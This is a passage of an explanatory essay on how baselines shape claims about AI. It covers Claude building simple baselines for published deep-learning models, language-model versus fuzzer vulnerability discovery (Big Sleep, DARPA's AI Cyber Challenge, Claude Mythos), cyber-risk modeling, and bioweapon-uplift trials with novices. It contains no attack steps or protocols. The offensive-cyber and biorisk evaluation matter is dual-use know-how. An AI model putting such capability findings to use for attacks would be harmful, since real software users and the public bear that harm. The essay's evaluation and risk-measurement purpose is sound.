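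After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC (the ranking score used in the aftershock study) fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Political scientists had built the regressions to explain past wars rather than to make predictions.

Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. In one, the test data included just 11 outbreaks of war. The model's AUC was 0.85, but the true value could plausibly have been from 0.66 to 0.95, and its lead over the other models could easily have been due to chance.

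### A language model builds the baselines

Building a good baseline takes time and some knowledge of the problem. Peer reviewers rarely have the means to do it, and some models are published without any baseline. Wolfrath and colleagues describe a widely cited example, a model that predicted COVID-19 test results from symptoms. Logistic regression turned out to do almost exactly as well.

In October 2026, Ellington and colleagues reported trying to hand this work to Claude Opus 5, a general language model from Anthropic. They chose 36 prediction tasks from studies that introduced deep learning methods and were published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals since January 2024. The tasks included predicting how well chemicals dissolve, what force a finger exerts given recordings of neural activity, and where on a protein a drug might bind. The team did not use baseline results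 to choose the tasks, but they considered only studies with public data.

For each task, Claude received the training data and the test inputs without the answers. It worked offline with four CPUs, no GPU and no pretrained models. It wrote one program, which could run once for up to 30 minutes, and a separate system graded the predictions. The team repeated this five times per task and took the median. They calculated "simple baseline strength" by dividing the gain of Claude's program over a trivial predictor by the published model's gain over the same predictor.

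The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5 percent, and the mean was 85.7 percent. On 12 tasks, Claude's typical program matched or beat the published model. The team excluded 23 of the 180 attempts because the program crashed and produced no usable predictions. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6 percent and doesn't change the median.

A baseline strength of 95.5 percent can leave a small or a large gap in error, depending on the task. For predicting how chemicals dissolve, the trivial predictor's error was 1.10 and the published model's was 0.95. A baseline with a strength of 95.5 percent would have an error of about 0.96, and few chemists would care about the difference between that and 0.95. For the energies of carbon chains, the two errors were 11.2 and 0.25, so a baseline of the same strength would have an error of about 0.75, three times that of the published model.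 Hand's comparison of classification methods had the same problem, and Ellington and colleagues themselves warn that equal increases in strength need not be equally useful.

On six tasks the median strength was below 50 percent:

| What the model predicts | Trivial predictor | Published model | Failed attempts out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly molecules stick to a catalyst (error) | 1.55 | 0.35 | 1 |
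| Energy of DHA, a fatty acid (error) | 7.74 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Energies of molecules in different shapes (error) | 2.25 | 1.16 | 1 |
| Which DNA changes near a gene alter its activity (AUC) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Where in the cell a protein is found (average precision) | 0.07 | 0.43 | 3 |
| Whether two strands of DNA bind (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.84 | 3 |

In all six, the inputs were raw sequences, atomic coordinates or text descriptions of a structure, not a table of ready-made measurements. Deep learning might be expected to help most with such inputs, because a program has to work out which features of a molecule matter. But Claude's programs did about as well as the published models on several other tasks with such inputs, including the carbon chains and RNA folding, so the type of input can't be the whole explanation. The ban on pretrained models may also have hurt performance on some of the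 tasks. For the last two rows, the median is based on only two successful attempts, and a few more might change it considerably.

Several features of the setup could have made the baselines look better than they were. The task descriptions given to Claude included the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. This gave Claude a target but revealed nothing about the test answers, and none of its programs used the score. Some of the baselines were also not very simple. The instructions called for a reasonable baseline, not a simple one, and relied on time and hardware limits to keep the models small. Of the 157 successful programs, 85 used boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a toolkit for neural networks. A win for one of those shows that a small model built in one go can match an elaborate one, but it doesn't show that deep learning was unnecessary.

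Memorization is harder to rule out, since Claude may have seen the papers or their data in training. A side experiment on nine tasks offers some reassurance. The team gave Claude less and less to work with and recorded the median strength:

| What Claude received | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Full paper and all the data | 0.88 |
| All the data, no paper | 0.82 |
| Abstract and a tenth of the training data | 0.62 |
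| Abstract and test inputs, no training data | 0.17 |
| Abstract only | 0.00 |

Claude did not do well without training data, which suggests it had not remembered the answers. Removing the paper made little difference, so Claude was not just copying the published method either, although it could still have recognized a famous data set. With nine tasks, only the drops in the last two rows are statistically clear.

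The comparison also has flaws that could bias the results in either direction. Ellington and colleagues used the published scores and did not rerun the deep models under the same conditions. In 13 tasks they compared a score from one split of the data with a single published figure, which was sometimes an average over several splits. A high strength doesn't mean that the original paper lacked a good baseline, because the formula compares Claude's program only with the published model and the trivial predictor. Scientists may still learn something from a model that predicts no better than a simple one, as Meade argued about the aftershock network.

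### The argument from breadth

A defender of general models could accept all of this and still argue that most people need one tool that copes with many tasks more than they need the best possible tool for one. A general model saves them from finding, building and tuning a separate tool for each task. That work can be hard, and McGreivy and Hakim say that even researchers with years of experience struggle to predict which solver will be fastest for a given equation.

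Most of the models in these audits were narrow, so they can't be defended as general tools. The recommenders, the mood models and the civil war models each did one job. In the fluid studies, the standard software was often the broader tool. It was written to handle many equations, which made it slower, while each network was trained for one equation or a narrow group. McGreivy and Hakim warn that such a comparison is likely to favor the network. In a 2022 conference abstract, they wrote that "versatility does not imply utility", in answer to some people who defend machine learning as a technique because it can be applied to almost anything.

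For a large language model, the argument is stronger, and part of it comes down to arithmetic. McGreivy and Hakim give a formula for when a specially trained network repays the cost of making it:

uses needed = (cost of the training data + cost of training) ÷ time saved per use

In the invented example above, the network saves about 0.56 seconds per run at equal accuracy. If preparing the data and training the network took 120,000 seconds (33 hours), it would save time overall only after more than 200,000 runs. The misleading hundredfold speedup would put that figure at about 1,200. The same calculation applies to anyone choosing between using a chatbot and building a narrow tool. For a handful of predictions, the chatbot may well be the sensible choice even if it is less accurate. A hospital that makes the same prediction for every patient can spread the work of building a better tool over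 thousands of uses.

In the study by Ellington and colleagues, a general model, Claude, built the narrow ones. Its breadth was essential, since no single narrow tool could have written programs for both protein chemistry and neural recordings. But that breadth was useful mainly because Claude could fit a model to each task's data. When it had only the test inputs, an abstract and its own general knowledge, its median strength was 0.17. That condition isn't quite the same as asking a chatbot for each answer, but the result suggests that Claude was much more useful for building narrow tools than for replacing them. A missing baseline is also harder to excuse when a general model can build one, at least where the data are available and a first attempt takes half an hour of computing.

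Users would still have some work to do, because about one attempt in eight crashed and the scores Claude calculated for its own programs only roughly predicted their results on the real test. Small instructions could also make a large difference. On the finger-force task, Claude's programs matched the published model when the task description included an instruction to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement. In the side experiment, Claude had the full paper and all the data but not that description, and the strength fell from 1.01 to 0.15.

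## Finding software flaws: general models, fuzzers and small models

Programmers had automatic tools for finding security flaws long before they had language models. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. The two main kinds of tool are fuzzers and static analyzers.

A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Most modern fuzzers also keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and alter it further. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for about a thousand open-source projects. A fuzzer can test only the code reached by its harness, a short program that passes the input along. It is also less effective when the input has to follow a complicated format, because the program immediately rejects most randomly altered inputs.

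A static analyzer reads code without running it and reports passages that match known patterns of error. It is fast, but it raises many false alarms and doesn't establish whether an attacker could reach the flagged code. Older analyzers also need a working build of the program. *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), a blog post about the widely used data transfer tool curl, describes this as a drawback because curl can be built in so many ways that nobody could analyze them all.

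When a company reports that a model found a flaw, we need to know whether one of these tools would have found it for the same money. The flaw's age doesn't settle this, because years of fuzzing remove the flaws that fuzzers are good at finding. The next tool will mostly find flaws that fuzzers missed, even if it is a worse tool. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, a fuzzer finds 80 percent of whatever flaws are present, and a model finds 60 percent. If the fuzzer goes first, it leaves 20 flaws and the model finds 12 of them, so the model's developer could truthfully announce 12 flaws that fuzzing had missed. If the model had gone first, the fuzzer would have found 32 flaws that the model had missed.

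### Big Sleep and a flaw in SQLite

Big Sleep was an early language model agent for finding software flaws, built by two Google teams on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that the agent had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release. The team had given the agent recent changes to SQLite as a starting point and asked it to look for related problems.

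SQLite's regular fuzzing had missed the flaw largely because the OSS-Fuzz harness left out the component that contained it, and another harness used an older version of the code without the flaw. The team therefore ran AFL, a standard fuzzer, on the same program that the agent had examined. AFL did not find the flaw in 150 CPU-hours.

The 150 CPU-hour AFL run is a real comparison, but not a very demanding one. A 16-core machine could finish it in under ten hours, and AFL is poorly suited to text formats like the one SQLite reads. The team acknowledged this and thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

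### The AI Cyber Challenge

A contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, provided a much larger comparison. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams searched for about 143 hours, without human help, through 53 projects based on real software. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 and fixed 43 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

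All seven systems combined fuzzers with language models, so these totals don't show which of the two found the flaws. In *SoK*, an analysis of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a fuzzer alone on the same flaws. They ran it three times, with 16 cores and up to six hours per harness.

| Planted flaws | Total | Fuzzer alone | Found only by the contest systems | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
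| In C programs | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| In Java programs | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| All | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

If finding nothing counts as the trivial result, the fuzzer's simple baseline strength against the seven systems combined is 34/54, or 0.63. The systems did outperform the fuzzer, especially in Java. Six of the seven each found 7 to 16 flaws that it missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the language models, since several teams had added little else to ordinary fuzzing. The models could work out a file format from the source code and reason about conditions that random input almost never meets.

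The exact ratio depends on the contest's design. The organizers made many of the C flaws easy to find so they could test how well the systems fixed them. The fuzzer also had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues ran it only on harnesses that led to a planted flaw. But for 15 of the 22 flaws that only the contest systems found, the task gave them a hint by showing them a recent code change that contained the flaw.

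One team, 42-b3yond-6ug, relied mainly on fuzzing and traditional analysis and used language models only in supporting roles. It scored 70.1 points for finding flaws, second to the winner's 79.6, although a bug in how it submitted fixes left it sixth overall. Theori's system, which relied most on language models, scored 54.3 but did best on Java. It stopped scoring partway through, probably because of a technical failure, so the points are weak evidence about which approach is better.

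Later work also favors combining the two. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a specialized system that, in its developers' own comparison, found 36 of 40 flaws from the contest, while Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, found 26. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared two ways to test PDF readers, a fuzzer that uses some help from a language model and a simpler approach in which the model writes every test file. The fuzzer found more flaws and produced at least three test files per second, while the simpler approach took a minute or more for each one. Depending on the model, model use cost $61 to $92 for the fuzzer and $76 to $175 for the simpler approach.

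### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general language model, and limited access to selected partners because of its skill at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026) searched for flaws by giving each copy of the model a whole program with its source code, a short request to find a vulnerability, and one file to concentrate on. The model could run the program to test suspected flaws, and another copy checked each report. The model had also ranked the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, so no person had to point it to the right code.

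About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library, cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw, among others. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A comparison with another tool should therefore use the cost of all the OpenBSD runs.

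FFmpeg is the stronger case against fuzzers because it is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs. At an assumed price of five cents per CPU-hour, $10,000 would buy 200,000 CPU-hours of fuzzing, over a thousand times what the Big Sleep team used. FFmpeg has probably already been fuzzed for longer than that, so spending another $10,000 on the same kind of fuzzing would probably not have found the flaw. A fuzzer may still be the cheaper way to find the kinds of flaws it detects well.

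Anthropic also tests its models on about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It grades the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached the lowest level in 150 to 175 cases and the second level in about 100. Mythos caused 595 crashes at those two levels. It also reached the highest level, complete control of the program, on ten targets, while the earlier models never went above the third level. The test compares models only with each other, although fuzzers had already searched this software. Running a fuzzer at equal cost from the same entry points would show how much the model adds.

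The results on curl, which its lead developer describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), were modest. Someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's roughly 176,000 lines of code and sent the project a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably including fixes for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The developer saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than those tools, but noted that they had run first, when there were more and easier bugs to find.

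The same post is good evidence that language models can find flaws the older tools miss. The curl project had used static analyzers and fuzzers for years, and the AI tools still led to hundreds of fixes. The developer calls the AI tools significantly better than any traditional analyzer. They can detect when code doesn't do what its comments describe or what a protocol requires, and they can check versions of the program that the project cannot build. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that the security company AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed curl flaws.

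### Small models and where to look

AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that far cheaper models could do much of what Mythos did. He gave eight small or inexpensive models the one function containing a flaw Mythos had found in FreeBSD, another operating system, with some notes on what the function does. All eight identified the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

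A program that calls everything vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the FreeBSD function. After a reader raised this, Fort tested six models on the function before and after the fix, running each model three times on each version. All 18 answers about the flawed version were right, but only 6 of the 18 about the fixed version were. The models were right 24 times out of 36, or 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for always answering "vulnerable". One model, GPT-OSS-120b, made no mistakes.

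Fort states clearly that these models did not search a whole program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that they received detailed hints about where to look and what to look for. The objection matters because nearly all functions are sound. If a program has 10,000 functions and five of them are flawed, a model that catches all five but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest produces about 500 false alarms. Fort answers that the system around the model, which is what AISLE sells, should narrow the search and check the results.

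The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second retest, in which the company Vidoc Security used two large models that were already commercially available. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Scanning cost under $30 per file. This suggests that Mythos was not the only model capable of finding such flaws, but it provides no evidence about small models.

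De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, used a small model in a search of more than 4,000 whole programs. Conventional programs first picked out suspicious functions, such as code resembling something that a project had already fixed elsewhere. A model with about 4 billion parameters then ranked these functions, and larger AI agents and people checked the top-ranked ones. The search ran on three desktop machines and led to 187 confirmed flaws, 12 of them critical.

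The total overstates the small model's contribution, because the conventional programs did most of the narrowing. The model had an AUC (the ranking score used for aftershocks) of 0.73 when telling flawed functions from sound ones, but only 0.56, barely above chance, when the sound function was the fixed version of the flawed one. The team also tested the ranking on 75 publicly known flaws. The relevant function was among the first 25 in its project's queue in 21 percent of cases, 1.4 times as often as in random order. The 187 flaws also can't be compared with Anthropic's finds, because De Wachter and colleagues chose projects without known fuzzing, which are easier targets than FFmpeg.

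### From flaws to harm

A flaw does no harm until somebody uses it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) separates candidate reports, accepted vulnerabilities, findings with a demonstrated impact, fixes, and complete attacks that would work in practice. Headline figures often come from one of the early stages. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of potential flaws of high or critical severity, but maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of everything Mythos had found, partly because people checked the most severe reports before sending them to maintainers. Outside experts reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89 percent of them.

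Other researchers have also counted fixes and working attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that the systems in the DARPA final found 25 real, unplanted flaws and fixed 12 of them. According to De Wachter and colleagues, OpenAI reported 948 flaws in Linux, each with a proposed fix, at about $1,280 per flaw. Carlini and colleagues tested whether models could build attacks on Firefox using flaws that the next version of the browser had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. That is a very large difference in capability, but the test did not measure harm to real victims.

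Two papers from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, try to estimate the harm itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by governments. For each, they multiplied four quantities:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

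They estimated each quantity first for a world without useful AI and then for one in which attackers have full access to it. The difference is the marginal risk. In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, for a yearly total of $10 million. If AI raises each of the first three numbers by 20 percent and the damage per success by 10 percent, the total rises to about $19 million, or 1.9 times the damage without AI. But if the success rate without AI was really 6 percent, the damage without AI was $12 million, and $19 million is only 1.6 times that.

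The starting level therefore matters as much here as the control group does in an uplift study. Murray and colleagues based it on past attacks, using figures from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. The rates of these attacks should already reflect whatever ordinary software the attackers had, including fuzzers, so the study avoids comparing an attacker who has AI with one who has no tools.

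The starting level may still include a little help from AI. The team assumed that any AI available to attackers at that stage could not solve even the easiest benchmark task they used. In support, they note that in May 2024 GPT-4o solved only five of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench (12.5 percent). But it did solve some, so the line between attackers with and without AI help isn't entirely clear.

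One specialist reviewed each starting model, and the team usually accepted the changes that reviewers suggested. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of 12 probabilities. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but this small test shows only that the reviewer could spot those particular errors.

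The estimates of what AI adds are much less certain. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine experts made the estimates. For the others, a language model made them by playing five different experts. The human experts expected far larger increases in the ransomware scenario than the simulated experts did. The modeled risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

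A baseline without AI works for measuring how much AI as a whole has added. But a company that used it to decide whether to release one new model would overestimate that model's effect, because attackers can already download others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable on cybersecurity tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. AISI cautions that open models may not catch up as quickly with the more recent jump in capability from Mythos. Until they do, the best freely available model would be a lower baseline than Mythos but a higher one than no AI.

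## Biology trials with novices: what the comparison group was given

Murray and colleagues had to estimate what AI adds to cyberattacks largely from past attacks and expert judgment. For biological misuse, researchers have more often measured uplift directly, in trials that compare people who have a language model with people who have only the internet.

Trials with novices had become urgent by 2025. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on practical questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use that knowledge to do laboratory work.

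### Written plans and small pilots

The early trials tested older models on written plans. In one, published in 2024 by RAND, an American research institute, 15 small teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and the internet and some with the internet alone. Gupta and colleagues report that the difference in the plans' viability was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. With so few teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and because they were the public versions, they sometimes refused to help.

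OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, had 100 participants, 50 with PhDs in biology and 50 students who had taken some biology. Some had only the internet, and others also had a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Anthropic's 2025 trial of its Claude 4 models had a very different result. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from Deloitte scored the plans. Anthropic put the average score with Claude Opus 4 at 2.53 times the control group's. No plan can score above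 the maximum, so the control group must have averaged less than 40 percent of it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that plans written with Claude had far fewer critical failures.

A good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* argues that tests of written plans miss physical bottlenecks, and that answering the skeptics would probably take trials in a real laboratory. Anthropic ran a very small trial of this kind in 2024, with eight people and basic procedures. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so a model had little room to help.

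Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a slightly larger pilot, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it.

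Participants who failed could try again. Romero-Severson and colleagues report final totals of four successes in the treatment group and three in the control group, but they describe only one further success in the control group, which would make its total two. The treatment group had 3 times as many successes as the control group after one attempt and either 2 or 1.3 times as many after two, and the gap was never more than two people. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The team says the results are consistent with uplift but too few to measure it.

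### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public laboratory trial so far comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. The team randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the developers' safety filters off.

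From June to August 2025, participants attended up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulate the laboratory work of making a virus. The materials were harmless, and the team kept the tasks separate so that nobody assembled anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own methods and materials. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

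The main measure was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| DNA assembly | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
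| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main measure (P = 0.759) and slightly better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear result (P = 0.059), and people with models succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63 percent of those without (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks because Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit, not for harm, and did not adjust for testing several tasks.

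The trial was also too small, given how low completion rates turned out to be. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. The control group's actual rate was 6.6 percent. At that rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised completion to about 17 percent. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence on whether there was a moderate one.

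In an analysis not planned before the trial, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the estimate was 1.32 because the model also used the results of the separate tasks.

Participants with models also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models than of the comparison group reached every step except the final one of DNA assembly. The results for the steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounts for this, the probability of a benefit was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

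How people used the models may explain part of the modest result. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded a picture, which might have been an easy way to check whether something looked right. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture. On DNA assembly, participants asked for materials sooner but did not ask for the right ones more often, because the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

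### Tests on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer ("in silico"). ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm.) The trial used eight sets of tasks and two groups of novices. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with models or without.

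The headline result is that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy:

odds = share of answers that are right ÷ share that are wrong

The control group's adjusted accuracy was about 5 percent, so its odds were 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18 percent, close to the just over 17 percent that Zhang and colleagues report. Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times the control group's level, which is still a large gain of 12 or 13 percentage points.

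It appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, where the paper states both. The experts had the internet but no models.

| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| One of the coding tasks | 0.167 | 0.778 | |
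| Long virology design task | 0.582 | 0.534 | |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the experts scored 0.325 and the novices 0.253. But the novices had up to an hour and a half per question on these tests, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes, so the comparison favors the novices.

The coding result comes from few people, since only about 15 did each of these tasks. The two scores are consistent with seven of nine people succeeding with models and one of six succeeding without them.

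On the long design task, the models did not help. All participants received a published paper that contained much of what they needed. Zhang and colleagues think the task therefore became one of reading rather than searching for information, and the control group could read the paper just as well. If they are right, providing the paper removed the advantage the models would have given. But the team also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this task alone can't show whether the paper explains the result.

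### Why the two trials disagree

Both trials tested models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. Neither result measures the much more capable models released since. The table compares the two trials with the others.

| Trial | Participants | Control group | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | 15 teams | Internet | Viability of a written plan | No significant difference |
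| OpenAI (2024) | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet | Accuracy of written answers | Up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, neither significant |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Basic internet resources | Score of a written plan | 2.53 times the control's with Opus 4 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Internet | Finishing a laboratory procedure at the first attempt | 3 of 5, compared with 1 of 5 |
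| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet, forums read-only | Finishing three laboratory tasks | 5.2%, compared with 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | About 18%, compared with 5% |

Part of the explanation is that participants can hand in the model's answer on a written test. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices, if anything, lowered the scores. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253. In a laboratory, participants still have to do the work by hand, even if the model gives them the right answer. YouTube's popularity with both groups fits this explanation, since a video shows what a movement looks like.

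Participants in the laboratory trial also had to succeed at several tasks. They could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, and they had to succeed at DNA assembly as well. If models raised the chance of success at both virus production and DNA assembly by a factor of 1.4, and these gains multiplied, the share of participants succeeding at all three tasks would roughly double, from 6.6 to 13 percent. A trial of this size would still miss this effect more than half the time.

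The written tests yielded far more data per person. The ten people in the first group produced roughly 400 answers between them, whereas each person in the laboratory trial produced one result: they finished the core tasks or they didn't. Zhang and colleagues can therefore be fairly sure that models help on questions like these, but much less sure that ten other people would benefit as much.

The intervals also overlap slightly, although the central estimates are far apart. If the control group's accuracy is 5 percent, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to accuracy between 2.4 and 5.3 times as high. The interval for a typical laboratory task was 0.74 to 2.62 times. The laboratory trial is the better guide to whether a beginner could do the physical work. The written tests show that lack of knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle, which matters more for people who already have the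 manual skills.

### When the control group scores near zero

How well the control group does also limits how large a ratio can be:

largest possible ratio = 1 ÷ control group's success rate

In the laboratory trial, 55 percent of the control group succeeded at cell culture, so the success rate with a model could have been at most 1.8 times the control group's. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the control group scored 5.1 percent, so the score with a model could have been almost 20 times as high, and it was 5.4 times as high.

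That test's scoring helps explain the low starting point. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if the participant marks every one correctly. Someone who guesses on each of *k* statements gets the question right with a probability of 1/2ᵏ, which is 6 percent for four statements and 0.1 percent for ten. Guessing on the shortest questions could therefore produce a score near the control group's 5.1 percent. The improvement is still real, and people with models were also ahead on a measure that gives partial credit. But scoring five times as high as the control group means less when the control group could hardly do the task.

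When success rates are near zero, their ratio is also very sensitive to chance. In the laboratory trial, four people with models and five without finished the core tasks. If two more people had finished with models and two fewer without, the ratio would have been 2 instead of 0.79. If nobody in the control group had finished, it would have been infinite.

Romero-Severson and colleagues nevertheless recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a task that most people can do with the internet can't reveal uplift. They also suggest making a task harder, for example by limiting the time. This makes a trial more sensitive, but a barrier chosen to make the control group fail also weakens the baseline, and the resulting ratio would not describe what a model adds in ordinary conditions.

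In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues proposed a rule that doesn't use ratios. They call an uplift material only if it passes two tests. The difference between the groups must be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, after a correction for the number of comparisons. It must also be at least a tenth of the scale:

score with the model − score without it ≥ 0.1 × (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

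Three invented results on a scale from 0 to 100 show how the second test differs from a ratio:

| Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 3 points | no |
| 5 | 17 | 3.4 | 12 points | yes |
| 50 | 62 | 1.2 | 12 points | yes |

The uplift must pass both tests on the same measure, once for plans written with the model from the start and once for plans revised with its help. The correction for multiple comparisons is strict, so with 20 comparisons, each would have to reach a P-value of 0.0025 instead of 0.05.

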